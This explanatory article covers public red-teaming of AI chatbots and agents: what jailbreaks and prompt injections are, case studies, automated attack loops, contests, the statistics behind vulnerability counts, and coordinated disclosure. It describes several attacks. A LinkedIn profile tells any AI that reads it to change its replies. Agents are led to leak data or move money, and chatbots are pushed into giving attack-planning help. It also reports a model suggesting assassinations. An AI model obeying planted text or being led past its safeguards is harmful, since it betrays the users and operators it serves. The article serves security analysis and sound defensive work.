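# Public red-teaming of generative AI products by outside firms, and how it differs from developers' own testing

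## What is public red-teaming, and what are the testers looking for?

In public red-teaming, people outside the company that made a released AI product deliberately attack it to see how it fails, then publish some or all of what they find. The testers include security firms, academics, campaign groups, journalists and ordinary customers, and they often do this without being asked.

TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* (November 2026) describes a fairly typical case. Researchers at the security company Check Point examined Lockdown Mode, an optional setting in OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT for people who handle sensitive information. The setting restricts ChatGPT's connections to outside services, which gives an attacker fewer ways to get private data out. Check Point found a way around it. The part of ChatGPT that displays web page previews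 should isolate each page from everything else, but the isolation was incomplete, and an attacker could have used the flaw to steal data or show the victim a convincing fake page. Check Point told OpenAI, which fixed the problem on its own servers.

### Model, safeguards and product

Nothing in that story depends on what the AI itself knew or was willing to write. A tester can target at least three things in a chatbot, though people tend to picture it as one.

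A generative AI product is built around a model, a program that has learned from a huge quantity of text or images how to produce more of it. Developers build some safeguards into the model by training it on examples of requests to decline, so that it tends to refuse similar ones. No line of code forbids the answer, so an unusual request can slip past. Other safeguards are separate programs, called classifiers, that scan the user's message or the model's reply and block what looks forbidden. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has a classifier system and, according to CyberScoop, gave US and UK government researchers access to it so they could look for ways past it.

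Testers often encounter several safeguards in one session. *Artificial Intelligence* describes covert tests that the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) ran on ChatGPT, Claude, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok in spring 2026. The GAO's auditors ran into refusals, answers that disappeared and suspended accounts. The model can refuse a request on its own, but some other part of the system has to delete an answer or suspend an account.

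The product is everything that turns the model into something people can use, such as the app, its memory of past conversations, its web browsing, and its links to the user's email or calendar. Many of these useful features can also help attackers steal data, and the memory feature stores private information that the model alone would not keep. In *HackedGPT*, the security firm Tenable described seven vulnerabilities and attack techniques in ChatGPT and warned that an attacker could use them to extract private information from users' memories and chat history.

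Safeguards such as Lockdown Mode can also sit at this level. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) presented it in February as a setting for business customers, and OpenAI extended it to personal accounts in June. In a post that month, the programmer Simon Willison (2026), who writes a widely read blog on the security of language models, approved of the design, noting that it appears to use fixed mechanisms rather than rely on an AI system's judgement, which a devious enough attacker can subvert. He also inferred from the setting's existence that ChatGPT without it does not robustly protect against a determined data thief. Check Point's finding shows that fixed mechanisms can have ordinary software bugs too.

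A company may have built very little of the chatbot that carries its name. In December 2025, somebody got the shopping assistant on the clothing retailer Gap's website to discuss sex toys and Nazi Germany, subjects it was supposed to avoid. Sierra, the start-up whose software powered the assistant, apologized, as The Information's *Corporate Chatbots Gone Wild* recounts. Sierra's head of communications said the same person had been trying this on more than a dozen of its clients' assistants, according to EMARKETER's *Gap's AI chatbot slip-up spotlights rising brand safety concerns*. So a flaw that a tester finds on one shop's website may come from the software of a supplier the tester doesn't know about, and may be present on many other websites.

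### Where the word comes from

Red-teaming means attacking or provoking a system to find out how it fails. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the colour to the Prussian army, which in 1812 adopted a tabletop war game with blue pieces for its own forces and red for the enemy. During the Cold War the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union. In the 1980s the National Security Agency set up red teams to probe classified computer systems, and commercial computer security later took up the practice.

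Few AI researchers knew the term "red-teaming" when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. By the following August it was widely used in the field, partly because of an event at DEF CON, a large hacker conference in Las Vegas. The White House co-hosted the event, and thousands of people signed up to attack eight language models from various companies. *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes challenges such as getting a model to confidently state a wrong answer to a maths problem or to reveal a fake credit card number.

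They did all this by typing prompts. In computer security, a red team breaks into a network or a building as a real intruder would, and CSET reports that some experts consider prompting a chatbot closer to stress testing. Majumdar and colleagues argue more broadly that red-teaming began as a way to question a plan's assumptions before anyone had committed to it, and that AI companies have reduced it to a search for bad outputs from a finished model. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) argues for treating AI red-teaming as a specialised branch of red-teaming in computer security, so that testers also examine the parts of a system that are not AI. The Check Point case is good evidence for that position, since a tester who only prompted the model would have missed the faulty preview.

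The US standards agency NIST defines a red team as a group *authorised* to simulate attacks on an organisation's systems (cited in WTOP, 2026). Majumdar and colleagues also assume, in their working definition of AI red-teaming, that the developer usually cooperates. Uninvited testers use adversarial methods without this authorisation or cooperation, so "public red-teaming" is a loose use of the term.

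Using an AI model to find bugs in ordinary software is different from public red-teaming, even when the software belongs to an AI company. CBS News' *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT* describes one such search for bugs, in which researchers used Claude to break into ChatGPT in less than 72 hours.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

Most attacks on the model or its safeguards go by one of two names, and people mix them up constantly.

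A jailbreak is an input by which a user gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to block. The term is borrowed from iPhone owners who got round Apple's restrictions to install their own apps (Fortune, 2023). In January 2024, the London musician Ashley Beauchamp could not get the delivery firm DPD's chatbot to connect him to a person, so he started playing with it. He got it to swear at him and write a poem about how terrible DPD was, and Fortune (2024) reported that it also called DPD "the worst delivery firm in the world". Beauchamp was the user and got the output he asked for, and the only harm was embarrassment to the company. Some jailbreaks work for only a single answer. Developers worry much more about universal jailbreaks, in which one technique unblocks a whole class of forbidden behaviour.

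A prompt injection is text that a third party plants where an AI product will read it, and that the product then follows against its user's interest. Tom's Hardware's *LinkedIn recruitment spam becomes Olde English prose* describes a harmless example from May 2026. A LinkedIn user, tired of automated messages from recruiters, added a passage to their profile instructing any AI that read it to address them as "My Lord" and write in the English of the year 900. The recruiters' software followed these instructions, although the recruiters had typed nothing unusual. A more harmful injection could be hidden in an email and cause someone's AI assistant to hand over their contacts while sorting the inbox.

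Prompt injection works because a language model receives everything as one stream of text. Schneier on Security's *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) compares it to a drive-through customer asking for a burger and the contents of the cash drawer. A human cashier would treat only the burger as an order, but a model doesn't firmly separate its owner's instructions from the material it is supposed to work on.

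Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", complained in a March 2024 post that people kept using it when they meant jailbreaking. maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* quotes him as saying that jailbreaking attacks the safety filters built into a model, whereas prompt injection attacks an application that joins untrusted text to a trusted prompt written by the application's developer. The name echoes SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Read literally, Willison's definition might also cover what Beauchamp did, since DPD's software presumably joined his messages to the company's instructions. The narrower sense, in which a third party plants the text, is more useful for working out who is harmed.

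Not everyone distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking. The Schneier on Security article uses "prompt injection" for users whose prompts get a model to break its own rules. Two standard catalogues of AI security problems, OWASP's Top 10 list for language models and MITRE's ATLAS, classify jailbreaking as a kind of prompt injection, according to Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks*. Pillar, itself a security vendor, complains that other vendors advertise "prompt injection protection" without specifying which attacks they mean. Published counts of prompt injections may likewise consist largely of jailbreaks.

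### What counts as a flaw

"Jailbreak" and "prompt injection" are names for attacks. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) has the most careful vocabulary for the weaknesses behind them, which was needed to build a common reporting form. Its broadest term is *flaw*, a set of conditions or behaviours that allow someone or something to violate an explicit or implicit policy about safety, security or other undesirable effects. An *incident* is a real-world event that has already resulted in harm, loss or a policy violation. *Hazard* and *vulnerability* both mean a set of conditions that may lead to an incident, but safety engineers use the first term and security professionals use the second.

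In practice, whether a flaw is a hazard or a vulnerability depends largely on intent. The form includes questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone with bad intentions could use it. A chatbot that gives dangerous mental-health advice in response to an innocent question is a hazard, because no attacker is involved, while one that a stranger can induce to reveal someone's messages has a vulnerability. Either becomes an incident when it happens to a real person. The DPD poem probably qualifies as an incident even though nobody was hurt, because a policy violation is enough and a delivery firm presumably has an implicit policy against its chatbot swearing at customers.

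The most troublesome distinction, however, is between content flaws and security flaws. A content flaw lets a product produce text or images that its rules forbid. The GAO tested for content flaws. In under 12 hours per platform, its auditors used common techniques to get past the safeguards on all four platforms and obtain information that would help someone plan a physical attack. Researchers from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning non-profit, and CNN also tested for content flaws, posing as 13-year-old boys planning violence. GMA News' *Happy (and safe) shooting!* reports that eight of the ten chatbots they tried gave assistance in more than half of their responses.

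A security flaw lets somebody reach data they have no right to or trigger unauthorised actions. Check Point and Tenable found flaws of this kind, and many attacks on agents, which are AI products that act on the user's behalf, exploit them too. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reported that four research teams broke agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. Their targets ranged from Claude's browser extension to an agent's stored memory.

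Once a researcher demonstrates a security flaw, there is little left to argue about. Everyone agrees, for example, that one person's chat history should not reach another person. Content flaws are still disputed after they have been demonstrated. The GAO accepts that the information it obtained was not new, but argues that the platforms assembled viable plans within hours, where the work would otherwise have taken weeks or months. A sceptic can answer that a serious attacker would have put in the weeks, and the GAO's defenders can reply that many would-be attackers never get that far. Examining the chatbot's output more closely will not settle this, because the two sides disagree about what difference the output makes to the person who receives it.

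Content flaws are also a matter of degree. A model may refuse a request one day and grant it the next, so Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, want reports about a model's outputs to state how often the bad output appears. Developers tend to handle content flaws separately from security vulnerabilities. Google, for example, excludes content violations from its vulnerability reward programme and directs them to other channels.

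Content flaws and security flaws overlap. Jailbreaks mostly expose content flaws and prompt injections mostly expose security flaws, but a jailbroken agent that can spend money may do something much worse than write offensive text. CSET draws a similar distinction between AI safety (reducing harm from misuse or malfunction) and AI security (defending systems against malicious actors), and wants testing to cover both.

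### Who does the testing

Longpre and Appel place testers on a spectrum by how independent they are from the developer. Staff who test their own company's system are first-party evaluators, outsiders under contract are second-party, and people with no contract are third-party. Longpre and Appel also note grey areas throughout the spectrum.

The outsiders whom companies hire or invite to test their systems have varied backgrounds. For GPT-4, OpenAI recruited 41 researchers and professionals from fields such as chemistry, law, education and nuclear risk, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Other testers work for outsourcing firms that test other companies' systems. Professionals also seem to differ on whether to focus on security or content. In *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study, two people from outsourcing firms described their job as simulating attacks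 to detect technical risks, while several other interviewees emphasized catching harmful content before it reached the public.

Between May and August 2025, OpenAI gave the UK government's AI Security Institute unreleased prototypes of its safeguards and versions of its models with the guardrails removed, CyberScoop reported. Such testing counts as the developer's own, even though outsiders carry it out, because the developer chooses the testers and sets the terms.

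Bug bounties combine features of independent and company-run testing. A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for reports of flaws within a published scope. The bounty hunters work for themselves and choose their own methods, but the company invites them and sets the rules. The DEF CON event was also a hybrid, since it was a public contest on models that the companies had supplied.

Some testers are uninvited, such as Tenable, the Center for Countering Digital Hate and Beauchamp, whose parcel was not delivered. Public bodies may test with or without the developer's permission. The GAO tested covertly, while the UK institute had permission. Uninvited testers generally see only what a customer sees, and the vendor may be unable to tell them from attackers. Sierra called the person who manipulated Gap's assistant a "bad actor", but a security researcher could have typed the same things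 and differed only in what they did with the result.

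## How do outside firms find so many vulnerabilities, and what do their counts mean?

Outside testers usually see only what a customer sees, but they can find hundreds of bad outputs because software makes most of the attempts. Haize Labs, a New York start-up, became known for this kind of testing in June 2024.

### Haize Labs

Three recent Harvard graduates, Leonard Tang, Steve Li and Richard Liu, had founded Haize Labs about five months earlier. *Unveiling Vulnerabilities*, an unsigned account of the launch, lists ChatGPT, the image generator Dall-E, the video generator Pika and a code-writing system among the products they tested. Many of these tools produced violent or sexual material, gave instructions for making chemical and biological weapons, or helped automate cyberattacks. The Washington Post and the technology site VentureBeat both covered the company. Best of AI's *Haize Labs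 is using algorithms to jailbreak leading AI models* (2024), a digest of the VentureBeat article, puts the total at dozens of models, including some for audio, video or web pages.

Haize told the makers what it had found and posted a list of examples on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Starlog, which reviews GitHub projects, pointed out that the list contains no model names or success rates, so a reader can't tell whose product failed or how often. Its reviewer also complained that the list "demonstrates a problem you need to purchase a solution for".

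Tang called Haize an "independent third-party stress tester" and hoped it would become a "Moody's for AI", publishing safety ratings of popular models much as Moody's rates bonds. In February 2024, Haize had already launched a public ranking of how well models resist attack. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced the ranking in *Introducing the Red-Teaming Resistance Leaderboard* (2024). Haize Labs wrote on its blog that many of the attacks in the research literature were contrived and unlikely to occur in real use.

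The comparison with Moody's was perhaps more apt than Tang intended. Moody's earns most of its rating fees from the issuers of the bonds it rates, an arrangement that drew fierce criticism after the 2008 financial crisis, and Haize also took money from the companies it tested. Anthropic was a client at the launch. OpenAI paid Haize to help test GPT-4o, as Tang told Sherwood News in *The crash test dummies for new AI models*. The Cognitive Revolution's *Red Teaming o1 Part 1/2* interviewed Haize staff about their work on OpenAI's later model o1.

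Ratings never became Haize Labs' main business. In May 2025 its home page advertised tools to test a customer's AI system, judge its outputs, monitor it and strengthen it (Haize Labs, 2025). By 2026 Haize was also building AI agents for large companies, according to AI Engineer's *Haize Labs*. On 17 September 2026 Beacon Software, a Toronto company that buys small software businesses, announced that it had bought Haize for an undisclosed sum. *'No shortage of AI for the Fortune 500'* (Dina, 2026) reported that Tang became Beacon's vice-president of AI research and his team became its applied research group. They now work on AI for the 45 companies Beacon owns, whose customers range from campgrounds to construction firms. *Beacon buys New York's Haize Labs to boost AI reliability* (Nichols, 2026) lists Air Canada, Deloitte and Epic Games among Haize's other past clients.

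The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, publishes what is probably the nearest thing to Moody's ratings for AI today. Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) graded AI companies and failed three of them: xAI, the Chinese developer DeepSeek and the French developer Mistral. Reviewers mark companies on matters such as how they assess risk, so a customer can't tell from a grade how easily a company's chatbot breaks.

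### Who sells testing now

Several other firms do the same kind of work, and the leading developers are customers of many of them. Gray Swan, based in Pittsburgh, helps Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind stress-test models before release and also runs public contests (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). The Information reported that the same three developers have hired Irregular, which studies how people might use models for cyberattacks or fraud and recommends ways to prevent it. Alice, which red-teams models for Anthropic, Google and Cohere, raised $140 million in August 2026 (Dina, 2026, *Schwartz*).

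Other vendors offer software that customers run themselves, much of it free. Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026) compares 16 tools, ten of them open source. Nvidia's garak scans a model for jailbreaks, prompt injection and leaks, while Microsoft's PyRIT lets a red team script attacks that span a whole conversation. Firms such as Mindgard and Adversa AI sell continuous testing of agents. Of the six commercial vendors, only Enkrypt AI publishes its prices, which range from free to $1,499 a month.

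Larger companies have been buying these toolmakers. Zscaler owns SPLX, Anaconda owns Enkrypt AI, and CrowdStrike has announced a deal to buy Dreadnode. OpenAI now owns Promptfoo, the most popular of the tools that Agent Security Index recommends, so anyone who tests ChatGPT with Promptfoo is using OpenAI's own software.

### The automated loop

Most automated red-teaming runs as a loop. The tester first decides what would count as a failure, such as a chatbot explaining how to commit a particular crime, and gathers some starting inputs. A program, often a language model, writes many variations on them. The tester's software sends each variation to the product and records the answer. A judge scores each answer against the definition of failure. The judge is usually another language model, since there are too many answers for people to read. The program keeps the inputs whose answers scored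 best, varies those, and starts again.

Haize's blog describes the task as a search through the "combinatorially infinite space of language". *Fuzzing in the GenAI Era* (Tang, 2025) compares it to fuzzing, an older technique in which programmers feed software many varied inputs until something breaks. A fuzzer for ordinary software can often detect success because the program crashes, but a chatbot doesn't crash when it gives a forbidden answer, so the loop needs a judge to tell forbidden answers from permitted ones.

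Part of the method goes back to 2023, when researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built one of the first automated attacks on language models. The New York Times (2023) covered the work and interviewed one of them, Matt Fredrikson, who now runs Gray Swan. Their program needed access to a model's internals, so it worked on models that anyone could download. But some of the attacks it found also succeeded against closed commercial models. Haize inferred that different models share underlying weaknesses. In its own early research, Haize developed a version of the attack that it said ran 38 times faster.

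Developers and ordinary software companies also run such loops. Salesforce's *Automating the Adversary* describes an in-house tool that generates hostile prompts and checks the responses, partly so that fewer employees have to read harmful material. Tang, discussing Haize's work, has also called the manual search slow and traumatising.

The numbers get so large in large part because, once the loop has found one input that works, it looks for similar ones, and many of them work for the same reason. The loop is also limited by its starting inputs and its definition of failure. In *On Generative AI Security*, a February 2025 post, Schneier passed on lessons from Microsoft's red team, including that automation can help cover more of the risks. A reader, Clive Robinson, objected that automation mostly speeds up the search for known kinds of failure. He's right about most of the output, but the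 objection seems too strong, since a random variation can occasionally turn up something new.

### Specialists and crowds

A human specialist tries far fewer inputs, but can notice a failure that nobody had thought to define. Nathan Labenz, an AI researcher whom OpenAI invited to test an early version of GPT-4, told Sherwood News that the model once suggested assassinating leaders in AI, naming them and giving reasons. A judge checking for bomb recipes, for example, would have passed that answer.

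Specialists can also survey many products with a fixed set of techniques. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested 17 popular text-generation and chatbot services this way for *Investigating LLM Jailbreaking of Popular Generative AI Web Products*. The researchers tried to make each product generate unsafe content and reveal sensitive data, such as its training material or the hidden instructions from its developer. They were able to jailbreak all 17 in some form. The results describe the products as of November 2024, and developers have since replaced most of the underlying models.

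Open competitions bring in far more people. At the 2023 DEF CON event, about 2,200 contestants chose from 21 challenges in 50-minute sessions and held more than 17,000 conversations with the models. The event was very large for its time, but *What an Effort to Hack Chatbots Says About AI Safety* (2024) notes that contestants tested only text models, leaving out images, audio and video. Researchers at Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that helped organise the event, said that public red-teaming could not substitute for other safety measures.

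Gray Swan has since made the competition permanent. It opened its Arena, a website where people win money for breaking AI models, in September 2024. The most successful contestant was a lawyer from Melbourne. Fredrikson told Kahn that contestants could break some open Chinese models within minutes, while models from OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, though clever contestants usually broke them within about a day.

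In spring 2025 Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute ran a larger contest, this time aimed at agents. Zou and colleagues (2025) analysed it in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*. Contestants attacked 22 agents in 44 simulated workplaces and other settings, trying to make them leak data, move money or break regulations. More than 60,000 of the 1.8 million attempts succeeded. Nearly every agent violated its rules on most of the tested behaviours within 10 to 100 tries.

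The 2026 successor, which Gray Swan launched on 20 October, focused on prompt injection. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI provided $300,000 in prizes, and Gray Swan released new scenarios weekly until 2 November. The rules require a human participant to operate each agent under test, and Gray Swan bars anyone who ignores an agent that starts doing things it shouldn't.

Fredrikson says that models have become substantially harder to break since 2024, and that attacking agents takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot. As a result, he says, fewer people are now both able and willing to do it, although about 15,000 remain in the Arena's online community. So a drop in successful attacks in a contest could mean that the products have improved or that fewer skilled people took part.

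Contests have one large advantage over a vendor's list of examples. The organisers can record every attempt, including the failures, so they can report successful attacks as a share of all attempts.

### Four things to count

A firm that reports "thousands of vulnerabilities" may be counting prompts, outputs, techniques or root causes, and the choice of unit can change the number by a factor of a thousand or more.

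Suppose a tester has three techniques, all of which exploit a single weakness in the way a developer trained its model. The tester tries each technique on 40 forbidden requests and words each request in 25 ways, which makes 3,000 prompts. The software runs every prompt ten times, and each run has a one-in-five chance of producing a forbidden answer. The tester ends up with about 6,000 forbidden answers and about 2,680 prompts that worked at least once, all from three techniques and one weakness. A firm could truthfully put any of these numbers in a press release, but it will probably choose one of the larger ones.

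The most useful count depends on the reader. Someone who wants to know how often the product misbehaves needs both the 6,000 outputs and the 30,000 runs that produced them. The developer's engineers care more about techniques and causes, since a single repair might prevent all 6,000 outputs.

The CVE programme, which keeps the standard public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, generally gives a separate number to each flaw that a vendor can fix independently. This convention doesn't fit language models well. If three attack techniques work against a model and the developer retrains it to resist one, the other two may stop working or may be unaffected, and nobody can be sure which until the retraining is over. Counting root causes in advance therefore involves a lot of guesswork.

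Counts grow quickly when testers combine techniques. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* reports research in which mixing simple, already public techniques produced "tens to hundreds" of universal jailbreaks for two of the four frontier models tested. Ten techniques yield 45 possible pairs and 120 possible triples, so a tester could reach "hundreds" with about a dozen techniques. The finding is still a problem for those two developers, because blocking one combination may leave many others open. However, the difference between those two models and the other two is more informative than the total number of jailbreaks.

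The results of the 2025 agent contest can sound alarming or reassuring, depending on which figure is reported. Contestants made 60,000 successful attacks, which was about 3.3% of their attempts. The contest had 22 agents and 44 scenarios, so there were at most 968 pairings, with an average of at least 60 successes each. Contestants presumably reused attacks that worked. For a company about to deploy one of these agents, the most useful result is that most attacks needed no more than 100 tries to succeed, because a determined attacker can easily make that many.

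Noam Schwartz, the head of Alice, says that "there are infinite ways to break an AI". If he's right, a raw count mostly measures how long the testers kept going. A tester who doubles the computing budget will find more jailbreaks in the same product, even though the product is no more dangerous. Counts can rank products only if testers run the same attacks on each one, the same number of times, and use the same judge to assess the results.

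No common standard enforces this. *Anthropic calls for AI red teaming to be standardized* (Lazzaro, 2024) reports that in June 2024 Anthropic called for the industry to standardise red-teaming and proposed a framework. In *Excerpt from the Leonard Tang interview*, Tang complains that a bill that would have required outside testing never specified what to test for or how many prompts to send. He says that a couple of dozen prompts more or fewer can decide whether a behaviour appears at all.

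### How many tries?

Tang's point about a couple of dozen prompts follows from simple probability. If an attack works with probability *p* on each independent try, the chance that it works at least once in *n* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. A technique that works 2% of the time therefore has about an 87% chance of working at least once in 100 tries (1 − 0.98^100).

| Success rate per try | Chance of at least one success in 10 tries | In 100 tries | Tries needed for a 95% chance |
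|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 299 |
| 2% | 18% | 87% | 149 |
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | 29 |
| 50% | 99.9% | over 99.9% | 5 |

A vendor can be right that its safeguard stops 98% of attacks while a tester is also right that the attack nearly always succeeds after enough attempts. Which figure matters depends on how many times the attacker can try against the same target. Someone jailbreaking a chatbot at home can keep trying until the vendor suspends the account. With a prompt injection, the attacker might get only one try at each victim, but could plant the text where a thousand agents will read it, and a 2% success rate would compromise about 20 of them.

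The same arithmetic makes findings hard to check. A person who wants a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-hundred behaviour needs 299 tries. Someone who tries only ten times has about a 90% chance of missing it, and may sincerely conclude that the report was wrong. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reported in July that Grok repeatedly refused when Axios journalists tried a jailbreak that Mindgard had demonstrated. Mindgard replied that repeated attempts could eventually succeed. The refusals don't refute Mindgard, but a firm whose jailbreak had stopped working could give the same reply, so a tester who relies on it should state a success rate. Some bug bounties pay only for findings that recur with a specified reliability.

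Small samples leave a lot of uncertainty, even when an attack works often. If an attack succeeds in five of ten tries, the estimated success rate is 50%, but the 95% confidence interval (exact binomial) runs from about 19% to 81%. With 50 successes in 100 tries, the interval shrinks to about 40% to 60%. If a table ranks one chatbot above another because it failed three times in ten instead of five, the ranking mostly reflects chance.

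The automated loop can also overstate success rates, because it keeps whatever scored well. If 1,000 prompts each work 1% of the time and each is run ten times, about four will succeed at least twice by chance. The loop will record those four as having a success rate of 20% or more, though they are no better than the other 996. Testers can correct for this by running the selected prompts again and reporting only the new results.

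All these calculations assume that tries are independent and that *p* stays constant. Neither assumption quite holds for a real product. The developer may change the model from one day to the next, and a safeguard may become stricter after a user's first few attempts. A tester can therefore need many more tries than the table suggests, or have no chance of succeeding.

### When the judge is wrong

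The number of successful attacks also depends on the judge. When success is rare, a judge that looks quite accurate can produce a count made up mostly of false positives.

If a tester makes 10,000 attempts and 100 produce harmful answers, a judge that catches 90% of harmful answers will correctly flag 90. If the judge also wrongly flags 5% of the 9,900 harmless answers, that adds 495 false positives. The tester will then report 585 successful attacks, a success rate of 5.85%, which is almost six times the true rate of 1%.

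A tester who knows the judge's error rates can correct the reported rate by subtracting the false-alarm rate, then dividing by the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. Here that gives (5.85 − 5) ÷ (90 − 5), or 1%, which is the true success rate. But a small error in the false-alarm rate can change the result a lot. If that rate were really 5.5%, the corrected success rate would be only about 0.4%. It's usually simpler to have people read the flagged answers, and reading 585 would take a few days at most.

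One kind of false alarm occurs when a model agrees to help with something harmful but supplies useless or invented instructions, which a careless judge will still score as a success. Made-up output is an even bigger problem in the search for security flaws. hCaptcha's *How we verify API vulnerabilities on generative APIs* (2026) describes researchers trying to establish whether Google's Gemini was leaking one customer's prompts to another. A language model can make up text that looks exactly like a stranger's private message, so an apparent leak may not contain anyone's data.

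Judges can also miss harmful answers. *Know Thy Judge*, a study of commonly used safety judges, found that changing only the style of a model's outputs could raise a judge's miss rate for harmful answers by up to 24 percentage points. A tester using such a judge would report too few successes. Two firms could test the same chatbot with the same prompts and publish very different numbers because the chatbot's settings produced formal answers in one test and chatty answers in the other.

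Automated counts are still likely to be too high overall, because the loop keeps the inputs that the judge scores as successful attacks. If the judge mistakes a certain kind of harmless answer for a harmful one, the loop will find that kind of answer, count it as a success, and search for more.

### Who pays the testers

Most of the firms that publish these counts also sell something to fix the problem. Fuel iX's *Hundreds of vulnerabilities in 24 leading GenAI models* advertises a report on chatbots with attack success rates of "up to 64%". Visitors have to fill in a form to read the report, and are told that someone will be in touch soon. The 64% is the worst result among the 24 models, not a typical one. The figure can still be true, but a company that sells safety products has a financial incentive to choose the unit that gives the highest count, the weakest model and the judge that counts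 the most attacks as successful. It has no such incentive to report that the chatbots held up well.

The incentive can reverse when a firm also sells to the company it tests, since a firm that hopes for another contract with OpenAI may hesitate to embarrass OpenAI in public. According to Sherwood News, OpenAI also usually asked its outside testers to sign nondisclosure agreements covering certain details of the vulnerabilities they found. Readers of the public findings can't see what the firm found under contract, so they can't tell whether a developer is missing from a list because its product is secure or because it is a client.

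Tang told Sherwood News that he and his co-founders started Haize partly because "you could not take the frontier labs at their face value", and that models needed a tester "totally divorced from any sort of conflict of interest". But he also said in the same interview that OpenAI had paid Haize for its work and that Anthropic was a customer. Haize was, in Longpre and Appel's terms, a third-party tester when it attacked a product uninvited and a second-party tester when the developer was paying.

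The firms can reasonably reply that developers are the only people who can repair a model, and that paying clients read the results. Haize's home page carried a testimonial from Mrinank Sharma, who led work on resistance to attack at Anthropic, saying that the findings allowed his team to "act quickly and efficiently" to improve its models, though a testimonial on a vendor's home page is an advertisement. When Haize launched, Graham Neubig of Carnegie Mellon argued more broadly that outside tools bring an impartiality that a developer's evaluation of its own model lacks. A firm can also point out that its business depends on finding flaws, since a tester who went easy on every client would soon have little to sell.

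That last argument is stronger for private work, where the client wants to hear bad news before its customers do, than for public ratings, where the client would rather keep the bad news private. This may be one reason Haize's public ranking remained a side project while its testing business grew, though the simpler explanation is that companies pay for testing and hardly anyone pays for a ranking.

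Contests have a milder version of the same problem. The developers who sponsor Gray Swan's prizes also supply many of the targets. Gray Swan also sells these developers private testing by contestants who have signed nondisclosure agreements, sometimes on models without their safeguards. But a contestant who breaks a sponsor's model wins the sponsor's money, so contestants have no reason to hold back.

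Testers with nothing to sell provide a useful check on the firms' claims. The GAO got past the safeguards on all four platforms it tried. The *Online Harms AI Audit* (June 2026), from the Media Ecosystem Observatory, a research group at McGill University in Montreal, tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI with adversarial conversations covering the categories of harm in a proposed Canadian law. The GAO's result supports the firms' basic claim that a motivated outsider can break these products, but it doesn't support the size of the vulnerability counts they report.

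## How does coordinated disclosure work, and where does it fit generative AI badly?

In coordinated disclosure, someone who finds a flaw reports it privately to the vendor and publishes it only after giving the vendor time to fix it. Software security has worked more or less this way for decades. People who find jailbreaks have tried to use the same process, with mixed results.

### The process in ordinary software

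Suppose a researcher discovers that a flaw in a company's backup program lets strangers read customers' files. The researcher privately tells the company which version is affected and how to reproduce the problem. Vendors commonly acknowledge such reports within 24 to 48 hours, according to CERT/CC's *Choosing a Disclosure Policy*. The company's staff then triage the report by reproducing the flaw, judging how serious it is and passing it to the right engineers, who write a patch. The researcher and the company agree on a publication date, normally 45 to 90 days after the report. On that day the company tells customers which version to install, and the researcher usually publishes a technical account.

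The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University steps in when a vendor doesn't answer or when a flaw affects many vendors at once. CERT/CC says its staff first check the report and decide whether to take the case. They turn down some valid reports because the flaw is minor or they lack the time. If they accept, they contact the vendor, help test a patch if necessary, and warn other companies that build on the affected product. The finder still owns the information and can publish it at any point.

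Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC by default publishes a flaw 45 days after the first report, even if no patch exists. It considers 45 days tough for a large organisation and doubts that a shorter deadline would help. But it also rejects keeping unfixed flaws secret, because people who find flaws and see no responsible way to publish them often go public on their own to force the vendor to act. If the vendor disputes the finding, CERT/CC also publishes the vendor's objection.

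A published flaw usually gets two labels. The first is a CVE identifier, a catalogue number that lets everyone refer to the flaw by the same name. For example, CVE-2014-0160 is Heartbleed, a 2014 bug that exposed the memory of a large share of the world's web servers. Many vendors are authorised to number flaws in their own products, and CERT/CC assigns a number in cases it handles when no vendor can or will. The second is a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The score reflects how easily an attacker could exploit the flaw (over the internet or only in person, with or without a password) and how much damage this would do to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the system and its data. An IT department with thousands of unpatched flaws uses these scores to decide what to fix first.

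### Shorter deadlines

Since 2021, Project Zero, a Google team that looks for serious flaws in widely used software, had given vendors the customary 90 days to produce a patch, plus 30 more for users to install it. Silvanovich (2026) announced in *Policy and Disclosure* on 13 November that the team would drop the extra 30 days and publish 90 days after reporting a flaw, whatever the vendor had done by then. The deadline will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028.

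Silvanovich's reasons all stem from language models. Attackers who use them are more likely to find the same bug independently. They can also work out a bug from its patch almost immediately, so withholding the details after a patch no longer adds much safety. Project Zero now finds several bugs a week in targets where it once found a few a year, and it no longer has time to negotiate with vendors over each one. The vendors it consulted worried that they would fix Project Zero's bugs ahead of worse ones reported by other people, or that some vendors would give up on a deadline they couldn't meet. Project Zero is therefore phasing in the cuts.

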